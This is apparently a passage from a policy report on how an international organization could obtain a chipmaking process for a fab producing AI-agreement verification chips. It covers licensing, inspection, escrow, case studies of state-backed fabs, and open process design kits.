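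Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company, took on a much harder process. IBM had announced its 2 nm technology in 2021 after making it in a research laboratory, so there was no production fab to copy. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's site in Albany, New York, in 2023 and 2024. About 80 later returned to Japan to install the process at the new fab in Chitose. The pilot line started in April 2025 and in July made a prototype transistor with the expected electrical behaviour.

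Rapidus has had more difficulty with memory. Eastmoney's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026), a Chinese news report citing people familiar with the matter, said in November that Rapidus still couldn't make usable SRAM, although it had needed stable production by the summer to stay on schedule. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, also reported that the transistors worked but the memory cells didn't.

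Design & Reuse's *Japan’s Rapidus delays full-scale AI chip production to 2028* reports that in early December Rapidus postponed its high-end AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later. An executive attributed the delay to design improvements that customers wanted. Simpler 2 nm chips for cars and robots are still due in the second half of fiscal 2027. These troubles are weak evidence about how a 90 nm transfer would go, but they are a good reason to avoid a process that has never been in production.

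### Why Powerchip left its Japanese project

SBI Holdings, a Japanese online financial group, planned to use Powerchip's technology in a fab in Miyagi prefecture that would make car chips from 2027. The plant would have cost about ¥800 billion, with up to ¥140 billion in state aid, according to a Nikkei Asia article reposted in SemiWiki's *SBI to look for new partner for northern Japanese chip plant*. Powerchip pulled out in September 2024.

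Powerchip said it had only ever offered advice, training and technology in return for fees and royalties. The Japanese industry ministry required at least ten years of production as a condition of the aid, and wanted Powerchip to help guarantee this because SBI had no chipmaking experience. According to TrendForce's *SBI Chairman Accuses PSMC of Dishonesty, Calls Breakup a Blessing* (2024), Powerchip argued that Taiwan's securities law prevented it from guaranteeing a factory it didn't control. Its chairman, Frank Huang, also questioned whether such a small and expensive fab could compete.

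At first, SBI said only that Powerchip had found the partnership difficult to maintain, according to Jiji Press' *SBI to End Plant Construction Tie-Up with Taiwan Chipmaker*. SBI's chairman, Yoshitaka Kitao, then accused Powerchip of dishonesty. He wrote that he and Huang had met government officials together, that Powerchip had received a detailed explanation of the subsidy conditions, and that SBI had made significant concessions. Huang denied the accusation.

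Both accounts could be largely true. Powerchip may have known about the guarantee and found it unacceptable only as its losses grew. It had also just signed the deal with Tata, under which it was paid for technology and the Indian side covered the cost of building and running the fab.

An international organization would start out much like SBI, with money but no experience making chips. Its member states would want assurance that production will continue, but a licensor with no stake in the fab has little reason to provide it. The states would have to carry the risk that production stops themselves or pay the licensor to run the fab for some years.

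### What inspectors need to see

Commercial licences restrict who can see the process recipe. Under its licence from Jazz, Hua Hong NEC could show Jazz's secrets only to employees who needed them and to customers who had signed a confidentiality agreement. Showing them to any other third party required Jazz's written consent. Under similar terms, inspectors from member states would be third parties, but their governments need assurance that the process contains no hidden changes.

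A saboteur could hide a Trojan in the process recipe, but only a crude one, because a machine setting affects every chip on the wafer. A slightly thinner insulating layer could make all the chips wear out after two years, and a different implant dose could make the sensor that detects voltage attacks less sensitive. The saboteur would need to know the chip's design to predict such effects. The organization could therefore have the licensor fix the recipe before the licensor sees the layout, and choose a recipe that other customers' chips already depend on.

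Masks, standard cells and memory blocks allow much more precise sabotage, so inspectors need to see all of their files. This access should be easier to negotiate, because the contract between Chartered Semiconductor and Motorola already allowed the licensees to pass design rules and library information to customers and design-software companies that signed confidentiality agreements.

The simplest arrangement would be to disclose the full recipe to every party. Each state's own engineers could study the process and would keep the knowledge after the licensor left. But the licensor would want a high price, and its government might object. Harack and colleagues conclude that agreements to transfer knowledge depend mainly on whether the recipient can show that it won't use the knowledge against the sender's interests. This matters less at 65 or 90 nm, because China, the United States and several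 other countries already make chips at those nodes. Secrecy obligations can also expire, as in Motorola's contract, which protected confidential information for seven years after disclosure.

A compromise is to disclose the recipe to auditors whom both the licensor and the parties accept. Motorola could have an agreed accounting firm check its licensees' royalty payments once a year, and the firm could report only what the audit required. Lucent and Chartered Semiconductor's *License and Technology Transfer Agreement* separates ordinary technical information from "restricted" information, which suggests how a contract could set different levels of access. In a verification fab, engineers from each bloc could read the full recipe in a secure room, compare it with the settings on the machines, and approve later changes. They would have to be there almost continuously, since a fab adjusts its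 settings all the time, and they would remember some of what they learned after they went home.

### A sealed process

The most secretive option is to let the fab's staff run the process without access to its details. There is a precedent in uranium enrichment. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany developed gas centrifuges together under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The company that inherited the technology, the Enrichment Technology Company, supplied centrifuges to plants at Tricastin in France and in New Mexico. The operators run them as "black boxes", with no access to the design or manufacturing know-how, even though the French operator's parent company owns half of the supplier. Separate treaties with France and the United States set the conditions.

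A sealed chip process would store encrypted settings on the machines. Operators would select a step by name, and only the licensor's staff could read or change its settings. The parties could record a hash of each encrypted file to detect later changes.

The comparison with centrifuges fails in two ways. An inspector can check an enrichment plant without knowing how the centrifuges work, by weighing the uranium that goes in and out and measuring how enriched it is, but no similar measurement shows that a chip does only what its design specifies. Centrifuges can also spin for decades with hardly any maintenance, whereas a fab's machines need constant adjustment, so the licensor's engineers would have to stay permanently, with secret control over the process.

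Sealing the whole recipe would therefore defeat most of the purpose of a joint fab. A hash of the recipe would reveal later changes but not a flaw present from the start, so the parties would again have to trust a single foreign company. Sealing one or two steps might be tolerable if inspectors could measure the resulting layers independently. For the other steps, auditors accepted by all parties look like the most realistic arrangement, with full disclosure if the licensor will sell it.

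### Keeping the licence in force

The organization could negotiate a permanent licence, paid in full at the start, that survives the licensor's sale or bankruptcy. One of TSMC's older contracts with Vanguard renews every year unless both companies agree in writing to end it. Jazz and Hua Hong NEC agreed to send disputes to arbitrators in Stockholm and to keep performing the contract during arbitration. These terms bind only the companies, so a government can still order a company in its country to stop.

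The licensor's government would therefore have to make its own commitments, either as a party to the AI agreement or in a separate treaty. It could approve the exports for the life of the agreement and promise not to revoke that approval while a dispute was pending. A notice period of three or four years would give the organization time to install another process. But governments usually insist on an exception for national security, and a broad one would make the promise nearly worthless.

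Escrow adds some protection if a government breaks its word. The licensor would deposit the recipe, test data and design files with a neutral custodian, who would release them if the licensor withdrew support. The licensor could encrypt the deposit and split the key among five states so that any three could decrypt it together. No single government could then block the release or take the files. Sending the files abroad counts as an export, so the licensor has to make the deposit at the start, while its government is still willing to allow it. The licensor would also need to update the files after every change to the recipe, and somebody should occasionally try to run a wafer lot using only the deposited files, because engineers won't discover what is missing until they use them.

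A mature process needs few updates once the fab has qualified it. If the organization holds a readable recipe and its own staff can run it, the organization can still make chips after a government ends the licence, though it loses the legal right to use the process and the licensor's help. The treaty could declare in advance that members will recognise the organization's right to continue using the process. If the process were sealed, whoever held the keys would decide whether the organization could continue.

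## How earlier state-backed fabs obtained their processes

The new fabs in Singapore, India and Japan are too new to show whether a licensed process keeps working for decades. Several older state-backed fabs have histories long enough to judge, and some failed. Other buyers avoided transferring a process by purchasing a fab that was already running.

### India's Semi-Conductor Laboratory

The closest match in size is the Semi-Conductor Laboratory (SCL) in Mohali, a government fab that makes chips mainly for India's space programme. It has depended on foreign processes from the start. *Semiconductor Complex Limited (SCL)*, a profile by the American arms-control nonprofit NTI, records that SCL collaborated with American Microsystems in the early 1980s and produced chips at 5 microns (5,000 nm) from 1984. A fire devastated the fab in 1989.

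In 2006, SCL's first choice, IBM, won a contract worth 5 billion rupees (about $110 million at the time) to upgrade the fab to a modern process, but it later withdrew. According to domain-b's *ISRO to upgrade its chip unit as IBM backs out of deal* (2008), IBM feared that chips for rockets and satellites would also end up in missiles. It wanted a guarantee against this from ISRO, the Indian space agency, and it needed US government permission to export the technology. A verification fab could give a more convincing guarantee about its chips, because inspectors from several states would see where they went, but it would be harder to guarantee that no engineer would ever use the know-how elsewhere.

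In November 2009, the Israeli foundry TowerJazz, now called Tower Semiconductor, announced a contract worth about $130 million with an unnamed "Asian entity" (TowerJazz 2009). *TowerJazz switches focus in huge deal*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, described the buyer as a government defence company. SCL is a civilian body, but it was very probably the buyer. Jatana and Desai write in their 2015 tutorial, *SCL 180nm CMOS foundry*, that SCL converted its fab to 200 mm wafers to run a 180 nm process from Tower.

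The price covered much more than a licence. According to Globes, Tower would renovate the clean rooms, build new ones, procure machines, and design the cooling and computer systems. It would then provide management, training and maintenance. The buyer wanted to make its chips domestically so that a diplomatic dispute couldn't cut off the supply, which is also the main reason for states to own a verification fab.

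SCL had finished at least two aerospace chips on the new line by 2015, according to Jatana and Desai. ISRO first used an Indian-made version of its 16-bit rocket processor in 2016 (ISRO, 2025). If SCL was Tower's customer, about six years passed between the contract and the first documented products. The process may have qualified much earlier, since a rocket processor needs unusually long testing. In March 2025, SCL handed over the first production lots of two 32-bit processors, one of which had already worked in orbit.

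SCL's output has stayed small. The Indian electronics ministry's *Preliminary Information Memorandum (PIM)* (2023) gives its capacity as about 750 wafers a month, including a separate 150 mm line for microscopic mechanical sensors. About 350 wafers a month could go to government buyers. According to *From design to tape-out in SCL 180nm CMOS integrated circuit fabrication technology* (2019), SCL also offers Indian universities and research institutes space on shared wafers, which carry several customers' designs.

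A verification fab would need the same 750 wafers a month to make ten million 25 mm² chips a year. But the same logic takes up roughly four times as much area in a 180 nm process as in a 90 nm one. The OpenTitan research layout would grow from about 50 mm² at 90 nm to about 200 mm² at 180 nm. At the same defect density as before, a 200 mm wafer would hold about 126 chips of that size, of which about 84 would work. Even one million chips a year would take nearly 1,000 wafers a month. SCL is a good model for the size of a verification fab, but its process suits only the simplest verification chips.

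After more than a decade, SCL still relies on its licensor, Tower, which supports the operation and maintenance of the line on site, according to Outlook Business' *Tata Semicon, Israel's Tower in Race for ₹4,000-Crore Revamp Bid*. SCL also needs a second round of investment. In a February 2025 tender, *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Augmentation & Enhancement of Existing 8-inch Fab*, it asks for a capacity of at least 1,500 wafers a month and enough duplicate machines to keep the line running through breakdowns. The contractor would supply 35 machines, 12 of them replacements, and upgrade 22 others. SCL also wants to license three additions to its process, for radio chips, high-voltage chips and image sensors.

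The government has set aside 45 billion rupees ($505 million) for the SCL upgrade, according to DIGITIMES's *India's state-run chip fab upgrade puts public-sector model to the test*. That is almost four times the value of the Tower contract. *Govt to infuse ₹4.5K-cr in SCL Mohali* (Sharma, 2025) reports that the responsible minister promised to raise production a hundredfold. If the minister meant an increase to the 1,500 wafers a month in the tender, SCL had been processing only about 15 a month. The government may instead be planning a larger expansion, or the figure may be rhetoric.

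Indian critics blame management as much as technology. One member told the Parliament of India that SCL appeared to have underused or poorly monitored two decades of modernisation money, and asked for an independent audit. Analysts interviewed by DIGITIMES warned that slow government purchasing could leave machines waiting for parts, and disliked that the upgrade was divided among several contractors. According to *Tata Cyient and Applied Materials units shortlisted as L1 bidders*, three companies made the lowest bids for the three packages. If yields disappoint, each could blame the others. An international organization would probably have strict purchasing rules too, and its members might want to share out contracts among their own companies. It should therefore put one technical director in charge of all the suppliers and let the fab buy urgent parts without a tender.

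### Brazil's CEITEC

CEITEC is a state-owned company in Porto Alegre that reports to Brazil's science ministry. Its products include chips for identifying animals, medicines, blood products and vehicles, according to *CEITEC*, a profile by the trade association SEMI. It chose an undemanding process. In December 2007 it agreed to license a 0.6 micron (600 nm) process from the German foundry X-FAB for a fab due to open in the third quarter of 2008, according to Semiconductor Digest (2007).

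CEITEC's fab opened in February 2010. McGrath (2010), in *Veteran chip exec envisions Brazilian mega-fab*, gives its capacity as about 1,000 wafers (150 mm) a week. CEITEC's chief executive expected it to lead to a large 300 mm fab within three years. Brazil never built the larger fab, and the small one didn't become a volume producer.

The licence may have contributed to this. Electronic Design's *X-FAB Brings First CMOS Fab To Brazil* (2007) reports that CEITEC would make prototypes and small volumes, while X-FAB would make larger volumes in Germany and Texas. This gave X-FAB access to Latin American customers and let CEITEC sell chips before its own fab was ready. When CEITEC launched a chip for cattle tags, Evertiq quoted an X-FAB executive who praised CEITEC for using a global supply chain and hoped to do more work with it on transferring know-how.

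This arrangement makes sense for a start-up, but it removes much of the pressure to finish the transfer. Customers had their chips, and Brazil could also buy similar tags from abroad. In 2020 the government decided to close CEITEC. A new government reversed the decision in 2023, but by then the company had lost many of its staff. The operators of a verification fab might be tempted to let their licensor make the early chips. The parties would then have to trust the licensor for those chips, perhaps for much longer than planned.

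### Two Russian fabs

Two companies in Zelenograd, near Moscow, acquired Western processes at about the same time, with very different results. Mikron, already an established chipmaker, arranged in 2006 to license a 180 nm process from STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian company, and was making chips with it about two years later. It then licensed STMicroelectronics' 90 nm process in a project with Rusnano, a state technology investor. The project began in 2009 and cost about 16.5 billion roubles (roughly $550 million). The line opened in early 2012, with a planned capacity of 3,000 wafers (200 mm) a month.

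Mikron moved from each process it had mastered to the next with the same licensor and many of the same engineers. It also had dependable orders for simple chips, for Moscow metro tickets and later for Russian passports and bank cards. Mikron kept producing chips after sanctions in 2022 cut off most Western parts and service.

Angstrem-T tried to build a much larger business from nothing. In 2008 the state development bank VEB agreed to lend it €815 million. Angstrem-T bought machines and a 130 nm process from the American company AMD, which was clearing out an old fab in Dresden, and later licensed a 90 nm process from IBM. But its fab building in Zelenograd was not ready, and the machines spent years in storage in the Netherlands.

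Angstrem-T had planned to make about 15,000 wafers a month but was producing only small quantities by the mid-2010s. Its process was old by then, potential customers had other suppliers, and US export restrictions in 2016 deterred foreign partners. It couldn't repay the loan and went bankrupt in 2019.

Sanctions hurt Angstrem-T, but most of its delay came before they took effect. An organization could repeat Angstrem-T's mistake by buying used machines before it had a building. The machines would age in storage while their warranties ran out, and the seller's engineers, who knew how to run them, would move on to other jobs.

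### The Pentagon's small foundry

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a US military agency in California, runs a foundry designed for small volumes. Commercial fabs drop old processes when sales fall, but weapons stay in service for decades and still need the chips. So DMEA licenses these processes from American companies, installs them in its foundry and keeps them there as long as the military needs them.

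The US government itself holds the licences to the process and the related intellectual property, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014), so a change of contractor doesn't endanger its access to the process. An international organization should likewise hold its licence directly, even if it hires a company to run the fab.

DMEA can run several processes in one building because it doesn't try to fill a production line with a single product. It calls the facility the Advanced Reconfigurable Manufacturing of Semiconductors foundry. The American companies lose little by licensing processes to it, since it supplies the government with chips they no longer want to make.

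The budget looks modest but steady. In 2013 the Pentagon planned to spend $44 million to $48 million a year through 2018 on the technology programme that includes the foundry. Moving to smaller nodes took extra money. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) shows that Congress added about $2.4 million for this in fiscal 2010. The Pentagon requested $20 million for a 90 nm foundry in fiscal 2013.

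DMEA shows that licensed processes can work at volumes too low for any commercial fab to accept. However, it had a much easier start than an international fab would. Its licensors and foundry are in one country, whose government is also the customer, so no licensor needs permission to export its recipe, and nobody has to persuade a rival state that the chips can be trusted.

### Buying a working fab

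Buying a fab with its recipe, machines and staff avoids most of the work of a process transfer, because the machines already match the recipe and the engineers already know both. The buyer can also inspect actual yields before paying. Owners of mature fabs sometimes sell them cheaply, because they are expensive to run at half capacity.

SkyWater, an American foundry, bought a 200 mm fab in Austin, Texas, from the German company Infineon in June 2025 for about $93 million. It received the building, the machines, about 1,000 employees, and the ability to make chips at nodes from 130 to 65 nm. Infineon kept its chip designs and customers, and agreed to buy wafers from the fab for several years under a contract worth more than $1 billion.

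The supply contract was worth over ten times the purchase price, and without it SkyWater would have needed to find other customers for a very large fab immediately. Austin can process about 400,000 wafers a year, or 33,000 a month. Ten million small verification chips would use about 2% of a year's capacity. An international organization that bought such a fab would have to keep making the seller's chips or pay for an almost idle fab. It could close off one part of the fab for verification chips, but both parts would have to share many machines.

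The sale raised little concern about the buyer's nationality, because the fab moved from German to American ownership. The sale of Newport Wafer Fab in Wales went very differently. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, was already a customer and minority shareholder when it took full control in July 2021, reportedly for about £63 million. Newport could process about 35,000 wafers (200 mm) a month, mostly for simple power chips at 180 nm and above. Because Nexperia bought the whole company, the previous owners kept no part of the fab or its process.

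In November 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the fab, the share it had acquired in 2021. The government was more worried about what Newport might do later than about the chips it was making. It feared that the site might return to work on compound semiconductors, which use materials such as gallium nitride in place of silicon, and that the know-how could leave Britain. It also worried that Nexperia would gain access to expertise at neighbouring companies. Vishay, an American company, completed its purchase of the fab for $177 million in March 2024.

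The Newport order came 16 months after the purchase, under a law that took effect in January 2022 but let ministers review earlier deals. An organization partly owned by China could expect the same objections in Britain and probably in most countries allied with the United States. It would need the host government's binding approval before paying for a fab. Beijing would presumably raise similar objections to an American share of a fab in China.

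Governments sometimes accept foreign ownership of a fab, even one that makes military chips. IBM ran the Pentagon's main source of trusted advanced chips until 2015, when it paid GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, $1.5 billion to take over its fabs. American regulators allowed the transfer, and the Pentagon continued the arrangement with the new owner (Merritt, 2017, *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*). The Pentagon was also developing ways to get secure chips from any foundry, which would have made ownership less important. Abu Dhabi was a friendly government, and the fabs stayed under American law. Britain likewise accepted an American buyer for Newport, so in these cases the relationship between the two governments mattered more than foreign ownership itself.

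Inspectors would also not have monitored a purchased fab before the sale. One company has controlled its machines, software and recipe, and most of its staff come from one country. The parties would have to examine all of this and replace part of the workforce, which would take up some of the time saved by buying the fab. They could do much of this work while the fab continued to make ordinary commercial chips, and start making verification chips only when both sides were satisfied.

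### What separated the fabs that worked

| Fab | Source of process and node | Published cost | Timing | Wafers a month | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL, India | Tower, 180 nm | About $130 million, if SCL was Tower's unnamed customer | Contract 2009; products by 2015 | About 750 on two lines | Works at low volume; upgrade planned |
| CEITEC, Brazil | X-FAB, 600 nm | None for the licence | Licence 2007; fab opened 2010 | About 4,300 (150 mm) | No volume production; closure ordered, then reversed |
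| Mikron, Russia | STMicroelectronics, 180 and 90 nm | About $550 million for the 90 nm project | 180 nm: 2006 to about 2008; 90 nm: 2009 to 2012 | 3,000 planned at 90 nm | Works, under sanctions |
| Angstrem-T, Russia | AMD, 130 nm; IBM, 90 nm | €815 million loan | Loan 2008; small output by mid-2010s | About 15,000 planned | Bankrupt in 2019 |
| DMEA, United States | Several American companies, older nodes | $44–48 million a year for a wider programme | No public figure | Small lots | Works |
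| Austin, United States | Bought from Infineon, 130–65 nm | About $93 million | Running when sold in 2025 | About 33,000 | Works; Infineon still buys wafers |
| Newport, Britain | Bought by Nexperia, 180 nm and above | About £63 million, reportedly | Running when sold in 2021 | About 35,000 | Forced sale to Vishay |

The timing of a fab's funding seems to matter more than the amount. Angstrem-T failed despite having one of the largest budgets, while DMEA has managed with far less. DMEA could plan on a similar sum every year, whereas CEITEC's survival depended on who won an election. SCL has kept going but now needs a large upgrade all at once. Member states could protect a verification fab by paying several years of running costs into a fund before construction starts.

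The three licensed fabs that work all had customers with a reason to buy from them specifically. India's space agency wanted chips that no foreign government could withhold, the US military needed parts that nobody else made, and Mikron supplied Russian public services. CEITEC's customers could get their chips elsewhere, and Angstrem-T planned to compete in a commercial market that had moved to newer processes. An AI agreement could give a verification fab the same advantage by requiring members to install the fab's chips. Since demand would probably peak early, the members should also agree on a minimum annual purchase.

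Continued help from the licensor also made a difference, depending on its form. Tower's staff worked inside SCL's fab, and STMicroelectronics helped Mikron through two generations of technology, whereas X-FAB stayed involved with CEITEC mostly as an alternative manufacturer. A contract should therefore give the licensor no share of the revenue from chips made outside the new fab.

These are only a few cases, and they differ in many other ways. Brazil had far less chipmaking experience than the United States, so CEITEC might have struggled even with steadier funding and better customers. The Russian pair is the most informative comparison, because both fabs were in the same city and faced export restrictions. Mikron had a working process and regular customers before the worst of those restrictions took effect, while Angstrem-T had neither.

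That is a reason for a verification fab to start with a modest process and get it into production while relations between the parties are still good. Licensing a 90 nm process and installing it in an existing small fab would fit the evidence better than building a new 28 nm plant. If the organization prefers to buy a fab outright, it could probably afford to, judging by the Austin price. It would be much harder to find a host government that accepts all the owners, and enough work to use the rest of the fab's capacity.

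## What open process kits supply and what they leave out

The fabs in the previous section all paid for a process or bought a plant that already had one, but some process information is now free. Since 2020, four chipmakers have published process design kits (PDKs) that anyone can download without signing a confidentiality agreement. Edwards writes in *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK* that foundries had kept such files secret for over twenty years.

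An open process kit is free, inspectors from every party can read it, and no government can take it back once copies are circulating. But it is meant to help people design chips, and a fab's staff need to know how to make them.

### What a kit contains

Herman (2025), in *Integrated Circuits design using open-source EDA tools and open-source PDK’s*, lists what goes into a kit. The main parts are:

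| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Process specification | The order of the main steps, and target values for transistors, wires and other devices |
| Layout rules | The smallest permitted widths, gaps and overlaps on each layer |
| Checking scripts | Software versions of the layout rules, and a test that the layout matches the intended circuit |
| Device models | Equations that predict a transistor's current at different voltages and temperatures |
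| Device generators | Scripts that draw a transistor or resistor at the size the designer chooses |
| Standard cells | Ready-made blocks of logic |
| Memory and input/output cells | Blocks of SRAM, and circuits that connect the chip to the outside |

Each standard cell comes as several files. VLSI-DA (2024) lists three types in SkyWater's kit: .lib files, which give the cell's speed and power use; .lef files, which give its outline and connection points; and .gds files, which hold every shape on every layer. Design software uses the .lib files to pick cells and the .lef files to arrange them, then inserts the full shapes from the .gds files at the end.

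### One transistor and one wire

IHP, a public research institute in Frankfurt (Oder), Germany, has published an unusually detailed specification for its 130 nm process. These are some of the values in IHP's *SG13G2 Process Specification* (2023) for the basic n-type logic transistor and the lowest layer of metal wiring:

| Property | Minimum | Target | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold voltage, at which the transistor switches on (V) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
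| Current when fully on (µA per µm of width) | 380 | 480 | 600 |
| Thickness of the insulating oxide under the gate (nm) | 2.45 | 2.65 | 2.85 |
| Resistance of a square of metal (milliohms) | 85 | 110 | 135 |
| Thickness of the metal (nm) | – | 420 | – |

A designer can use this information to work out a wire's resistance and how much current it can carry. A wire at the minimum width of 0.16 µm has a resistance of about 115 milliohms per square. A 100 µm wire is 625 squares long, so its resistance is about 72 ohms. It can carry 0.36 milliamps for 11 years at 105°C.

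The specification gives the oxide thickness, 2.65 nm, but not the furnace temperature, gases or time needed to grow it. It also lists 30 process steps in order, without settings. The first, "shallow trench isolation", separates neighbouring transistors with oxide-filled trenches. This one step includes several operations, each with its own settings. In the generic process flow in the textbook *Fundamentals of Modern VLSI Devices*, it begins with growing a thin oxide, depositing a nitride film, printing a pattern and etching through both films. The trench must then be etched, filled and polished.

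The specification also omits the metal layer's composition, deposition settings and etching gas. Multiplying the layer's thickness by its resistance per square gives a resistivity about 70% above that of pure aluminium, so part of the layer is probably another material, such as titanium nitride.

SkyWater has published more about the inside of its transistors. *Criteria & Assumptions*, a page of its documentation, gives the peak concentration of dopant in one region (the n-well) as 6 × 10¹⁷ atoms per cm³ and the region's depth as 1.1 µm. Multiplying the two shows that each square centimetre holds at most about 7 × 10¹³ dopant atoms. That is a useful starting point for setting an implanter, but many combinations of dose, energy and later heating would give the same peak and depth. The page also lists some implant angles, but no doses, temperatures, gas flows or times.

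Device models are also valid only within certain voltages. *1.8V NMOS FET*, another page of SkyWater's documentation, gives the valid range of one transistor model as 0 to 1.95 volts. Voltage attacks on a verification chip could go beyond that range, so its makers would need to take their own measurements outside it.

### Four open kits in late 2026

| | SkyWater | GlobalFoundries | IHP | ICsprout |
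|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 130 nm | 180 nm | 130 nm | 55 nm |
| Release | June 2020 | August 2022 | March 2023 | October 2025 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Conflicting notices |
| Maturity | Experimental preview | Experimental | Experimental preview | Work in progress |
| Price per mm² on a shared wafer, 2025 | $996 | $350 | €1,500 | $1,400–5,600 |

SkyWater, the American foundry that bought Infineon's Austin fab, released the first of these kits with Google. Antmicro, an engineering company, helped convert SkyWater's closed files for publication (Antmicro, *Open Source Process Design Kit from Google, SkyWater technologies and partners released*, 2020). Google then paid for eight free manufacturing runs on shared wafers. Google (2022) announced a similar programme with GlobalFoundries.

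Both programmes relied on Efabless, an American start-up that collected the designs and arranged their manufacture. It ran out of money and closed in early 2025. The kits remained available because anyone could keep a copy, but designers had to find another way to get their chips made. By December 2025, according to Herman, ChipFoundry and wafer.space were selling space on shared wafers. ChipFoundry uses SkyWater's process and wafer.space uses GlobalFoundries'. At wafer.space's price, a thousand prototypes of a 25 mm² chip would cost about $8,750.

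SkyWater also has a new owner, the quantum-computing company IonQ, whose $1.8 billion purchase the US Federal Trade Commission cleared in July 2026. According to Godoy's *FTC approves IonQ acquisition of SkyWater semiconductor foundry* (2026), the commission's chairman had wanted IonQ to promise rival quantum companies fair access to the foundry, but the two commissioners couldn't agree on conditions and imposed none. Evertiq's *IonQ receives approval to complete $1.8B acquisition of SkyWater* (2026) reports that SkyWater will continue to serve all kinds of customers. Even with an open kit, a future owner could change that policy or retire the process.

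In August 2026, SkyWater and IHP still warned against using their open kits for production. The warnings concern the published files rather than the manufacturing processes, which have been used to make commercial chips in large numbers. An organization would have to test the files much more thoroughly before relying on them.

IHP makes chips designed with its kit on its own 200 mm pilot line. It has offered free runs, but only for non-economic work such as teaching and research. IHP's guide lists "potential export restrictions" among its selection criteria, so a team that can download the kit could still be refused a run.

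ICsprout is a foundry that the Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University founded in 2021. ECOS Team (2025), an open chip design group, describes ICsprout's 300 mm pilot line and its 55 nm process with flash memory, which would provide the permanent memory that a verification chip needs. A chip the size of the OpenTitan research layout, about 50 mm² at 90 nm, would take up about 19 mm² at 55 nm and 104 mm² at 130 nm.

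On paper, ICsprout's process suits a verification chip best, but its kit is the newest. Its first test chip went to manufacture only in June 2025, according to F-Si (2025), a group that promotes open chip design. Herman counts 745 standard cells in the kit but describes them as "abstracted views", which normally means outlines and connection points without the full layout. Inspectors need the full layout to compare a chip with electron microscope images.

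None of the four kits covers 65 or 90 nm, the nodes that look best for a simple verification chip. Google (2022) announced plans for an open version of SkyWater's 90 nm process, but Herman's 2025 comparison of kits doesn't include one.

### The German security chip

A German project called VE-HEP used open tools to build a chip close to a simple verification chip. The chip was a hardware security module, which holds cryptographic keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. The project began in 2021 with funding from the federal research ministry and involved universities, companies and research institutes, including IHP.

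*Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS* (Henkes, Reith and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions of a chip. The first had an open-source processor, an encryption circuit, a circuit for the large-number arithmetic used in signatures, and 256 KB of SRAM. It measured 11.5 mm², of which the SRAM took up 10.2 mm². At the same density, the Baochip's 2 MB of memory would need about 82 mm², five times the area of the whole Baochip at 22 nm. The second version was slightly larger because its encryption circuit split secret data into random shares, so that an attacker measuring the chip's power use would learn less about the key.

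The team aimed for only 25 MHz, a quarter of OpenTitan's speed, after a bug forced it to switch off the software that chooses the size of each cell. The team also used mathematical proof to check the processor and found several errors in rarely used cases.

The VE-HEP team sent three designs for manufacture in 2023. *Driving an open-source based vision for a resilient supply chain*, by the OpenROAD project, which develops the main design software, reports that the first two produced working chips. Both used IHP's closed kit, because IHP had no open kit when VE-HEP began. The third used the open kit and was still being tested. VE-HEP therefore showed that open software can produce a working security chip, but the evidence for the open kit was incomplete.

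Preparing the first two designs for the fab also depended partly on closed software. The team used commercial tools to check the layout and to insert a scan chain, which links a chip's internal registers so that a tester can read them. IHP then used its own closed tools to add metal fill, small unconnected pieces of metal that even out the density of each layer. The fill would concern the parties to an AI agreement because the fab alters the layout after the designers have finished. Inspectors would have to approve the altered layout and confirm that the additions are harmless.

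The scan chain is itself a security risk. In experiments on other chips, the researchers used light to locate the registers and read secret data from them, even with test access disabled. A verification chip would need a test method that doesn't let attackers do this.

A verification chip also needs permanent memory and a trustworthy source of random numbers. The German chip had neither, because no suitable open designs existed. Design & Reuse reports that academic teams can now add proprietary permanent memory and key-generating circuits to chips designed with IHP's open kit. The offer covers only non-commercial research, so the organization would have to negotiate its own terms or design its own circuits.

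### Attempts to publish a recipe

LibreSilicon, a volunteer project, has tried to publish the manufacturing process itself. Its specification covers a 1 micron (1,000 nm) process with an option for flash memory. The project still labels the specification a work in progress, and it doesn't appear to have led to a complex working chip. At 1 micron, the OpenTitan research layout would cover about 6,000 mm², or about a third of a 150 mm wafer.

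Universities have done better with small experimental runs. In the 2000s, staff at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a 350 nm process on 150 mm wafers and published reports with the step list, implant settings and measurements. Their transistors and simple test circuits worked. But a verification fab needs millions of identical chips, whereas a research laboratory can succeed with a handful of good devices on a wafer. The OpenTitan layout would also take up about 750 mm² at 350 nm. No complete recipe for mass production at 130 nm or below appears to be public.

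### Developing a process to match a kit

An organization that has the machines and a chip design made for IHP's kit, but no recipe, could start by taking apart chips that IHP made. Its engineers could slice through a chip and measure its layers with an electron microscope, then use other instruments to measure how dopant concentration varies with depth. IHP also offers open test structures with documented layouts, which would give the engineers transistors and wires to compare with their own.

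They would then develop each operation separately on partly processed wafers, for example by trying several temperatures until the oxide grows to the right thickness. Combining the operations is harder because they affect one another. Heating the wafer to repair implant damage also spreads the dopants from earlier steps, and a single transistor measurement may depend on several settings.

The threshold voltage illustrates this. A simple model for a long transistor is

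$$V_T \approx V_0 + k\,t\sqrt{N}$$

where *t* is the thickness of the gate oxide, *N* is the concentration of dopant beneath it, and *V*₀ and *k* are roughly constant. IHP's target for a long n-type transistor is 0.20 V, with limits of 0.16 and 0.24 V. The second term is about 0.3 V. If the oxide is 2.85 nm thick instead of 2.65 nm, the threshold rises by about 0.02 V, half the permitted error.

The engineers could cancel the change by using about 14% less dopant. But lighter doping makes short transistors leak more when they are off, and IHP sets a separate limit on that leakage. Correcting one value can therefore push another out of range, so the engineers have to find settings that satisfy all the limits at once.

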